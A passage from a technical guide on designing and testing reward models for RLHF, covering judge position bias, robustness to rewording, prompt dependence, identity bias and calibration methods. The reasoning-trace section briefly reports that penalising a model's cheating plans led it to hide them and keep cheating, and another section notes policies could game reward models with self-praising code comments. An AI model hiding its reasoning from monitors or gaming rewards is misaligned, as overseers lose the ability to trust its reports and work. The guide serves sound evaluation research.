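A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% when the better answer came first and 0% when it came second. Some models come close to this. The first two rows of the table are from *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements of formal proofs, and the others are from Xu and colleagues' tests of instruction following.

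| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy in the other order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 94.9 | 9.8 |
| RRM 7B, a reasoning judge | 75.8 | 29.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 | 71.0 |

The two results for DeepSeek-Prover average 52%, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on position. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order matters most when the two answers are close in quality. This is a problem for policy training because sixteen answers from the same policy to the same question are often close in quality.

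Ordinary fine-tuning may not help much. *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a judgement as correct only if it is right in both orders, and plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on this measure by only 1.4 points. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers throughout reinforcement learning, which probably explains much of Rubric-ARM's stability. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* instead directly trains the model to reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped.

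Running the judge with the answers in both orders is a simple safeguard. Xu and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both. When they use the judge to label pairs for DPO, they discard any pair whose verdict changes with the order. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. In *FormalRewardBench*, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gave the same verdict in both orders 98.4% of the time and picked the wrong proof every time.

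A judge's average rate of picking the first answer can also hide position bias. A judge could favour the first answer on half of the questions and the second on the other half, and still average 50%. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a judge that at first favoured the second answer. Reinforcement learning brought its average close to 50%, but the rate still varied between batches until the team added a correction for position.

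Scoring one answer at a time avoids order effects between candidates, but position can still matter within an answer. Fein and colleagues found that strong reward models favour some options because of where they appear in a list. If the tutor writes multiple-choice exercises, the builder should check that moving the correct option doesn't change which reply scores highest.

### Reasoning traces

Many policies write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. The builder of an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences should usually leave this trace out of the input. Raters who saw only the final answer gave no information about the reasoning, and several thousand extra tokens could push the answer past the reward model's length limit. The builder should also remove the trace in the same way during reinforcement learning. The reward will still change the policy's reasoning, because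 the algorithm applies it to everything the policy wrote.

Published recipes differ on whether the reward model scores the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer. For DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, DeepSeek judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness from the whole response, including the reasoning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trains Qwen3 policies with their reasoning mode turned off, so there is no reasoning to score.

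Scoring the trace could catch harmful content or invalid steps that the final answer leaves out, but it rewards the policy for writing reasoning that looks good. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its reasoning could lead it to hide the plan and keep cheating. A safer option is to monitor the trace separately and keep the result out of the reward. If the tutor's students need to see the working, it should be part of the final answer, where raters can judge it.

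### What the starting checkpoint can handle

PIRA's results suggest that even a pretrained model can benefit from a short instruction, because training fits the head to whatever hidden states the instruction produces. Long rubrics and written verdicts are harder for the model, which has to keep track of several criteria, apply each to the right answer and write its verdict in a form that software can read. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* started from Qwen 2.5 instruct models, and Xu and colleagues used the post-trained Qwen3 8B. Even that model was the weakest judge in their rubric comparison until they trained it.

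A model trained in a subject may still be poor at judging answers in it. DeepSeek-Prover and Qwen 2.5 Math specialise in mathematics, yet they were among the worst judges of proofs in *FormalRewardBench*. A model that compares pairs well may also do worse when given a longer list. On one of Yang and colleagues' image benchmarks, R1-Reward, a 7B generative reward model, chose the best of four answers 58.8% of the time by comparing pairs but only 40.0% when it was given all four at once. GPT-5 scored about 87% with either method.

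The maths tutor's builder should begin with one answer per sequence, which works with any checkpoint on the shortlist and suits both best-of-16 and PPO. The builder should also use one extra training run to test a fixed scoring instruction on the leading candidate. If the reward model keeps missing explicit requirements, such as "use only methods from this chapter", the builder can add a short rubric to the input and train on examples that include it.

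## Testing whether the score survives rewording and reformatting

A good reward model should score an explanation about the same whether it ends "the answer is 12" or "so we get 12". A builder can test this by changing the input without changing the quality of the answers, then scoring it again. The usual method is to take a labelled pair of answers, change both in the same way, and check that the preferred one still scores higher. Comparing two answers helps because few changes have no effect at all on quality. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer makes it slightly worse, but doing the same to both answers shouldn't change which is better.

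### Accuracy after small changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to questions from the original RewardBench. Some changes use a fixed template, such as adding a random web link. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos or paraphrasing by software. The rest target code, maths or safety questions. They tested ten leading reward models as of December 2024, including these three, the last of which is generative.

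| Change | Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web link added to everything | 92 → 89 | 89 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
| Prompt and answers paraphrased | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Formats of the two maths answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
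| Comment "bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

Some of the accuracy loss from paraphrasing may be legitimate, because Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases and the team checked only a few by hand. The evidence from code comments is clearer. Accuracy hardly changes when both programs carry the same comment, so the reward models evidently treat the comment as evidence of quality. A policy could exploit this by adding comments that praise its own code.

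The maths result reveals a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution in its maths set puts the final result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, scores for correct solutions fell and scores for wrong ones rose. The Skywork model dropped from 95% to 73%. A reward model that went by format alone would have dropped to 0%, so Skywork was still scoring mostly on content, but its original 95% overstated how well it scored maths solutions.

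Meaningless edits can also raise accuracy. Adding phrases such as "and true is true" took another 8B model, QRM, from 71% to 83%. A builder should therefore count the pairs that flip in each direction, because opposite flips cancel out in the net change. They should also check the raw scores, because some edits barely affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot, which could make reinforcement learning unstable.

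These changes were the same for every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for changes that flip a model's preference, by having GPT-4o repeatedly reword the most influential words until the preference flips. This doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording causes a flip, but policy training also searches for high scores and could find the same weaknesses.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

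A pair can keep its order while its margin shrinks from 2.0 to 0.1. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this loss with the preference probability that the margin implies. For each pair, they compute

d = σ(margin before the change) − σ(margin after it)

The effect size is the average of d divided by its standard deviation. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result by randomly flipping the sign of each d, recomputing the test statistic, and repeating this many times. If the change does no systematic harm, positive and negative values of d should be equally common, so the real result should look like the results from the random flips. If c of B rounds give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, 4 out of 999 gives p = 0.005.

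A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size is above a tolerance the builder sets. Zang and colleagues also correct for running ten tests at once. They audited 26 reward models on chat questions, and the table shows how many lost a significant amount of confidence.

| Change to the prompt | Models affected | Change to the answers | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
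| Random web link | 13 | Translation | 22 |
| Random username | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Typos | 11 | Translation with Markdown and more detail | 11 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Quotation marks for emphasis | 2 | Longer version | 4 |

The paper concludes that changing the answer's style harms reward models more than adding noise to the prompt does. That holds overall, but translation and synonyms account for most of the difference. A stray web link in the prompt affected more models than Markdown or extra length in the answers did.

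A reward model that passes this audit can still fail another. Skywork's 27B Gemma model showed no significant loss under any of the audit's ten changes, yet paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 83% to 68% in *reWordBench*. Maths and code judgements were fairly robust in the audit, but it didn't include swapping formats between correct and wrong solutions.

Zang and colleagues then used each of ten of the reward models to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and the other on altered prompts and answers. When a reward model had a worse audit result, the policy trained on altered data tended to lose to the clean one more often (rank correlation −0.881). This comparison measures how well training withstands noise, not which reward model produces the best policy. The team chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger.

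### Pairing answers with the wrong prompt

A reward model could rank many pairs correctly without using the prompt, for example by preferring longer answers. One way to check is to score each answer under a prompt it wasn't written for. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) did this with four random prompts per answer, and with three related prompts that asked for something else. The penalty for a mismatched prompt is the average fall in score, in standard deviations of the original scores.

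| Reward model | Penalty, random prompts | Penalty, related prompts | Own prompt beats all four random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |

Random guessing would score 20% in the last column, so all four models clearly use the prompt. Missing special tokens can distort the test. Removing the end-of-sequence marker cut the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for most of the models that use it.

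Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which can distort single comparisons between prompts. These constants cancel in the average if the builder rotates the prompts so that each serves as a wrong prompt exactly once.

A reward model can penalize off-topic answers heavily even if the prompt has little effect on which of two reasonable answers it prefers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept each pair of answers together and replaced its prompt with random ones. For the reward model they tested, the margins between the paired answers' scores stayed centred near their original values. The two findings are compatible, because both answers can lose three points for being off-topic while the margin stays the same. A stable margin isn't always a fault, since a garbled answer is worse than a clear one under most prompts.

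*RMGAP* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the right choice depends on the prompt. It writes four answers in different styles, then a prompt asking for each style. Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B averaged 70% on this test, although it almost always matched an answer to its own prompt when the other prompts were random.

### Short prefixes and personal details

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman.", to the start of answers, although they describe this as changing the query's prefix. They compared two copies of one answer that differed only in the prefix. With a reward model trained from Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit, the copy with "I am a woman." beat the copy with "I am a man." about 90% of the time and the copy with no prefix 99% of the time.

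A win rate measures how consistently a reward model prefers one copy, but not by how much. A model that always scored one copy 0.001 higher would give that copy a 100% win rate and do almost no harm. So Kumar and colleagues also added the prefix to just one answer of a real pair. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15. Training on three copies of each pair with random prefixes greatly reduced these effects and barely changed ordinary accuracy.

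*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical answers under prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B gave higher scores under the white and male versions. A uniform shift like this cancels in GRPO. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. Because that bonus doesn't cancel, training would push the policy to tailor its answers to race or gender.

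### Training a more robust reward model

To make scores less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues paraphrased every training answer and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here, s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α = 10. The table compares ordinary training with this method on the four RewardBench categories.

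| Category | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, changing the questions lowered the reward model's score by 16.6 points without training on paraphrases and by 8.7 points with it. About half of that improvement came from the model doing worse on the original questions, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness on its own. Training on paraphrases also helped with other changes, such as typos and swapped formats, which is more encouraging.

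Answers obtained with the new reward model beat those obtained with the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons, across best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuning on the best-of-64 answers. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, was the judge. Among answers of nearly equal length, the win rates were 52% to 58%, from samples of 100 to 250, so the lowest is indistinguishable from a tie.

A builder could add the same penalty to Bradley-Terry training, since both versions answer the same prompt. But the model could then reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores, so the builder should check that reward variance hasn't collapsed.

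*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses cues that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and stock phrases. In the original data, about 60% of the preferred answers were the longer ones. The paper adds two kinds of training pair that use answers borrowed from other prompts. In the first, an answer written for the prompt is labeled as better than a borrowed one. In the second, two borrowed answers are labeled as a tie. Long borrowed answers often lose, so length doesn't predict the label as well as before.

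With Gemma 2 9B Instruct as the base model, this method raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard but fell by 4 on reasoning. Using the new model's choices to train a policy with DPO raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5% and made its answers almost 30% shorter. The method also increased the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million, so it needs over three times the compute.

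Mao and colleagues add no data. They split each margin into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't, choosing the prompt-free part g so that

average over prompts of σ(margin under that prompt − g) = ½

If a pair has margins of 3, 2 and 1 under three equally likely prompts, g is 2, so only 1 of the 3 points of margin under the first prompt depends on what the user asked. Training prioritizes pairs with a small or negative g, because a large g means the model can get the pair right without the prompt. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and 300,000 pairs, RewardBench accuracy was 72% with ordinary training, 77% with the RRM method and 82% with this method.

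### Starting checkpoint or training data?

Kumar and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that the data determines which cues a reward model favours. Before reward training, their language models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5 Large preferred the prefix "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon 7B preferred the reverse. After training on Reddit comparisons, the models had similar preferences and favoured "woman" and "black". Reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons instead preferred no prefix. The team tested the models before this training by asking them which answer was better, so the before and after results aren't strictly comparable.

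The form of the labels also matters. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained Qwen3 1.7B on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, the wrong-prompt penalty was about 2.8 standard deviations with regression on ratings. It was about 2.0 with both Bradley-Terry and regression on labels of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. The advantage therefore seems to come from the ratings rather than the regression loss.

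The starting checkpoint also has some influence. *Reward Auditor* tested Skywork's Llama-based and Qwen-based V2 models, which share their training data. Both models' confidence fell after synonym substitution and translation, but only the Llama-based model's fell significantly when typos or a random username were added. One pair of models isn't enough to show a general difference between the two families. A builder who finds a bias towards boxed answers should still look at the training pairs before trying another checkpoint.

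### A small test set for the maths tutor

The builder can start with 400 held-out pairs of the tutor's own solutions, one correct and one wrong in each pair, and make three altered copies of the set, one with typos in the question, one with both explanations reworded, and one with the answer formats swapped. A person should check that the rewording hasn't changed the mathematics. The builder should also rescore the unaltered pairs with a different batch size, to see how much the results vary when the text stays the same.

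Before looking at the results, the builder sets a tolerance, say an average loss of 0.03 in the implied preference probability. This is easier to interpret than an effect size, which can be large for a tiny loss that is nearly the same on every pair. Suppose the results are:

| Change | Average loss | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the question | 0.004 | 0.16 | −0.012 to 0.020 | Pass |
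| Explanations reworded | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.000 to 0.040 | Undecided |
| Formats swapped | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.061 to 0.119 | Fail |

The reward model passes if the whole interval is below 0.03 and fails if the whole interval is above it. This is stricter than *Reward Auditor*'s rule, under which a model passes if the test set is too small to detect a problem. About 2,000 pairs would settle the undecided case if the average loss stayed at 0.020.

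To test whether the score depends on the question, the builder can write 200 pairs of near-identical questions, such as "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and "Solve 3x + 5 = 26". The reward model scores both solutions, x = 5 and x = 7, under each question. It passes a pair if it scores x = 5 higher under the first question and x = 7 higher under the second. A reward model that ignored the question would never pass a pair, and random guessing would pass a quarter of them. If the builder requires 90%, a model that passes 150 of the 200 pairs, or 75%, fails the test.

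To fix the format failure, the builder can rewrite the training solutions so that each format is as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones, then retrain. The retest should use new questions, because choosing between retrained versions by their results on the old questions would gradually fit the reward model to the test.

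## Checking calibration

Limiting the loss in implied preference probability to 0.03 only makes sense if those probabilities match how often people prefer each answer. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers call a reward model "calibrated" when it has any of three different properties:

| Property | What should be true | Example of a failure |
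|---|---|---|
| Calibrated preferences | People choose an answer 73% of the time when the model implies 73% | They choose it 60% of the time |
| Comparable scores | A score of 2 means the same quality for every prompt | A wrong algebra solution outscores a correct geometry solution |
| Even scores for ties | Equally good answers get nearly equal scores | "Red" scores far above "green" as a color of the rainbow |

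The Bradley-Terry loss directly trains a reward model only to have calibrated preferences. It never compares scores across prompts, and in ordinary preference data one answer is always marked as better, even when the two are equally good.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether preferences are calibrated. The builder sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often it came true:

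ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − observed rate|

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 pairs of answers and every margin is 1, 2 or 4, so each margin can have its own bin. The prediction is the probability, implied by the margin, that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

| Margin | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 | 73.1% | 62.0% | 11.1 |
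| 2.0 | 300 | 88.1% | 73.0% | 15.1 |
| 4.0 | 300 | 98.2% | 88.0% | 10.2 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 11.1 + 0.3 × 15.1 + 0.3 × 10.2, or about 12 points, usually written as 0.12. The model is overconfident in every bin.

Halving all the scores reduces the margins to 0.5, 1 and 2, and the predictions become 62.2%, 73.1% and 88.1%. The ECE falls to about 0.001. The model still ranks the same 731 pairs correctly, so its accuracy stays at 73.1%.

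ECE is easy to compute wrongly from preference data. If the builder always lists the chosen answer first, the first answer wins 100% of the time in every bin, so even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders.

A useless model can also have a low ECE. For example, a model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, is a useful second measure because it also penalizes uninformative predictions. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have a measured ECE above zero because of sampling noise, about 0.02 on average for 1,000 pairs divided as in the example.

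### Different offsets for different prompts

Suppose the maths tutor's reward model gives these scores:

| Question | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Geometry | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 |

The geometry scores are 4 points lower, but the margins and losses are the same, so the offset affects neither training nor best-of-16.

The offset does matter if the builder wants the tutor to withhold solutions that score below a threshold. Any threshold low enough to let through the correct geometry solution also lets through the wrong algebra solution. The same problem occurred across languages, where far more Ukrainian than English answers passed the same threshold.

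*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses such as safety filters need a calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities. Such a layer could learn from labelled solutions how often those that score 3 are correct. But if the score is its only input, it will give the same probability to an algebra solution and a geometry solution that both score 3. Its probabilities may therefore be right on average but still be little help in choosing which solutions to show.

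### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* tests reward models that give each score an error range, which is meant to reflect how much the model is missing because it had limited training data. It compares four methods:

| Method | Source of the error range | Language model's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Disagreement among 20 small networks that read the same hidden state | Frozen |
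| Ensemble of adapters | Disagreement among 8 sets of low-rank weights, each with its own head | Adapted |
| DPO with dropout | Disagreement among 20 versions of a DPO model with random values switched off | Trained |
| Bayesian linear head | Uncertainty about the weights of a single scalar head | Frozen |

The team started from ordinary Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and Skywork's Qwen3-based V2 reward models from 0.6B to 8B. The adapter and dropout methods need more compute, so the team used them only on models up to 4B. The team trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, 77,000 from Skywork and 273,000 from Tulu 3, and tested on the original RewardBench.

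A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' error ranges don't overlap. *RewardUQ* ranks models with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 48 of them confidently, and is confident about 6 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 48/84 − 6/36, or about 0.40.

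*RewardUQ* concludes, mainly from the ranking score, that model size and starting checkpoint matter most. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from a Skywork checkpoint. When they started from ordinary Qwen3, they did worse than the methods that adapt or train the model. The Bayesian head had the best score in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback.

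Larger models were generally more accurate, but ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. The team attributes this to overconfidence in the larger models. Small models' predictions clustered around 50%, though their few confident predictions were slightly overconfident.

ECE was mostly below 0.10 across methods, model sizes and starting checkpoints. The error in the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability was mostly below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32B Qwen3 model. The ECEs may be similar partly because of how the team chose its training settings. It first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on UltraFeedback's validation set, then picked the one with the best ranking score from the rest.

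These results are therefore better evidence about accuracy and confidence than about which checkpoint gives the best-calibrated preferences. The Skywork checkpoints had also been trained on 26 million preference pairs beforehand, so their advantage shows the value of earlier reward training but is little evidence about which language model to start from.

Offsets between the heads of an ensemble can make it look very uncertain even when the heads give the same margin. Suppose one head scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both give a margin of 1, but each answer's scores have a standard deviation of about 7. *RewardUQ* limits this problem with a penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. That doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because the penalty pulls the average towards zero whether both answers are excellent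 or both are terrible.

### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the ECE of the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. RewardBench 2 gives most prompts four answers, so they turned the scores into the probability that each answer is the best:

P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

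Their appendix omits the exponentials from this formula, which is correct only if the scores have already been exponentiated. They pooled the four predictions for every prompt into ten bins and left out the Ties domain, whose prompts have several right answers.

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings didn't match perfectly. ECE was most closely related to the overall leaderboard score. Among the domains, the link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in maths and precise instruction following because one small slip makes an answer wrong.

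The number of prompts in each domain may also explain some of this difference. Safety and staying on topic make up about 54% of the pooled prompts, while maths and precise instructions make up about 19%. A model's ECE therefore depends mostly on the first two domains, which would strengthen their correlations with ECE even if the tasks were otherwise alike.

RewardBench 2 also mostly tests correctness, which can differ from agreement with human raters. If 73% of raters choose the correct answer to a hard question, a reward model whose scores imply a 73% probability for that answer is calibrated to the raters but underconfident about which answer is correct. A builder should decide whether the probability is meant to predict raters' choices or correctness before measuring ECE.

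Thies and colleagues also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on the top choice, or vice versa. A low ECE on four-answer questions is therefore only indirect evidence of calibration on pairs.

### Ordinal scores

The ordinal reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each answer a probability for every digit from 1 to 9. It computes the chance that one answer beats another by adding up the probabilities of the cases in which that answer gets the higher digit. If one answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the other has an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8, the first wins 32% of the time, the second wins 12%, and they tie 56% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't assign a probability to ties.

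In some of the training pairs, each answer is also labelled bad, normal or good. Training on these labels gives the digits an absolute meaning by moving probability towards 1 to 3 for bad answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones, and 7 to 9 for good ones.

| 32B model | ECE on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 without reward training | 26.7% |
| Ordinal reward model | 10.6% |
| Ordinal reward model with quality labels | 5.2% |

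This ECE measures whether the model puts answers in the right quality group, so it tests whether scores are comparable more than whether preferences are calibrated. The fall from 10.6% to 5.2% is encouraging but not surprising, because training on quality labels teaches the model almost exactly what the test measures. The table doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show how much ordinal scoring improves on the usual method.

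In a separate test with 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts, the model with quality labels mostly scored the good answers 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. The labels barely changed its average accuracy across four benchmarks, so their main benefit is that a builder can more easily set a threshold on the score.

### Equally good answers

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) gives separate credit for accuracy and for the margin between right and wrong answers. Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.4 and "blue" at 1.2 as colors of the rainbow, and the best wrong answer at 0.9. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the model earns the credit for accuracy. But "blue" is only 0.3 points above the best wrong answer, which is less than the 1.8-point spread among the right answers, so the model doesn't earn the credit for the margin.

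Doubling all these scores or adding 10 to them would change neither result, so the Ties test can't detect overconfidence or offsets between prompts. The test can also conflict with calibrated preferences. If 70% of people prefer one valid answer because it is worded more clearly, a calibrated model should score it about 0.85 higher.

There is better evidence that the starting checkpoint affects ties than that it affects ECE:

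| Starting checkpoint | Ties score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 64.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.3 |

With only 102 prompts, the differences between the Tulu 8B stages could easily be noise. The gap of more than 12 points between any of them and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is less likely to be noise, and so is the 22-point gain from the larger Tulu model. These models also differ in accuracy, which is part of the Ties score, so the table doesn't isolate how evenly they score the right answers.

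### Starting checkpoint and input format

None of these studies isolates how starting from a pretrained or an instruct checkpoint affects a reward model's ECE. The direct measurements are of language models answering questions, and their results don't agree.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested three versions of each of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

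| Model | Pretrained | Instruct, no chat template | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction training added 13.1 points to the ECE and the chat template another 2.7. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), however, instruction training worsened calibration in five of eight model pairs and improved it in three. It lowered the ECE of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.173 to 0.066 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.396 to 0.329, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for Llama. The effect evidently depends on the task and on how researchers measure confidence.

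A language model's calibration may not carry over to a reward model built from it. The reward model has a new head, and preference training sets the scale of its scores, so the language model's token probabilities may not affect its ECE much. Size also seems to affect the two kinds of model differently. In the table, the larger instruct model in each family has the lower ECE, whereas *RewardUQ* reports more overconfidence in larger reward models.

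Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the measure, when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the user supplied it. A reward model normally reads both answers in the assistant's turn. If it has the same bias, most of the effect should cancel in the margin between their scores, but the bias could still raise every score and change which answers pass a fixed threshold. In the wrong-template test, the Beaver cost model's scores shifted by about one point, which is direct evidence that input format can affect scores.

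A builder could measure how the checkpoint affects calibration by training one reward model from a pretrained model and another from its instruct version, using the same preference pairs. If rescaling each model's scores removes the difference in their expected calibration error (ECE), the checkpoint mainly changed the scale of the scores.

### Repairs after training

**Temperature scaling** divides every margin by one number, T:

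P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T)

The builder chooses the T that gives the lowest average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs. In the ECE example, T would be about 2. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate T for each of its reward models on 11,026 pairs and tests the result on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. Fitting a single number takes far fewer pairs than that. With margins like those in the ECE example, 400 pairs would give T a standard error of about 0.2.

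Temperature scaling corrects overall overconfidence or underconfidence. It doesn't remove offsets between prompts or shrink the margins on ties relative to other margins. It also can't correct a model that is overconfident in algebra and underconfident in geometry, unless the builder fits a separate temperature for each subject. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which calibrates a model that checks reasoning steps, sometimes uses isotonic regression instead. This method fits a rising step function rather than a smooth curve, so it can correct different errors at different confidence levels, but it needs more data.

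Because rescaling the rewards changes how much the KL penalty counts in PPO, a builder who applies the repair there should tune β again.

**Per-prompt normalisation** removes offsets. GRPO does this by subtracting the average reward for a prompt's answers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) instead replaces each score with the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats, counting ties as half. An answer that outscores 90 of 100 samples gets 0.9. With 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that every possible answer's estimate is within 0.14 of its true share.

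Balashankar and colleagues used these shares as rewards in PPO. The resulting policy did better than policies trained with several other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about as well on summarisation. Only the order of the scores matters, so the scale of the original rewards has no effect and reward variance is roughly the same for every prompt.

The result is a rank, though, so a high value doesn't mean that an answer is good. If all 100 solutions to a hard question are wrong, the highest-scoring one still ranks near 1, and a threshold of 0.9 would accept it. Ranking can also exaggerate small differences in score. Three equally good answers with scores of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 when ranked against one another. These ranks also aren't probabilities that one particular answer is preferred to another.

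Before applying a threshold, it is better to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This cancels the per-prompt offset, so the differences are comparable across prompts if the references are about equally good.

Length correction addresses one common reason that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. The builder collects pairs that people consider equally good, estimates how much the score rises with each extra token, and subtracts that amount for each token. Without the correction, a rise of 0.002 per token would add 0.6 to the score of an answer that is 300 tokens longer, which implies a 65% preference for it over an equally good shorter answer.

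The builder should estimate the slope from tied pairs. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correction based on all pairs could also remove credit for a useful extra step and make the preferences less calibrated.

| Repair | Calibrated preferences | Comparable scores | Even scores for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Repairs the overall scale | No | No |
| Share of the policy's answers beaten | No | Removes offsets, but gives only a rank | Can make them worse |
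| Subtracting a reference score | No change | Yes, if references are equally good | No |
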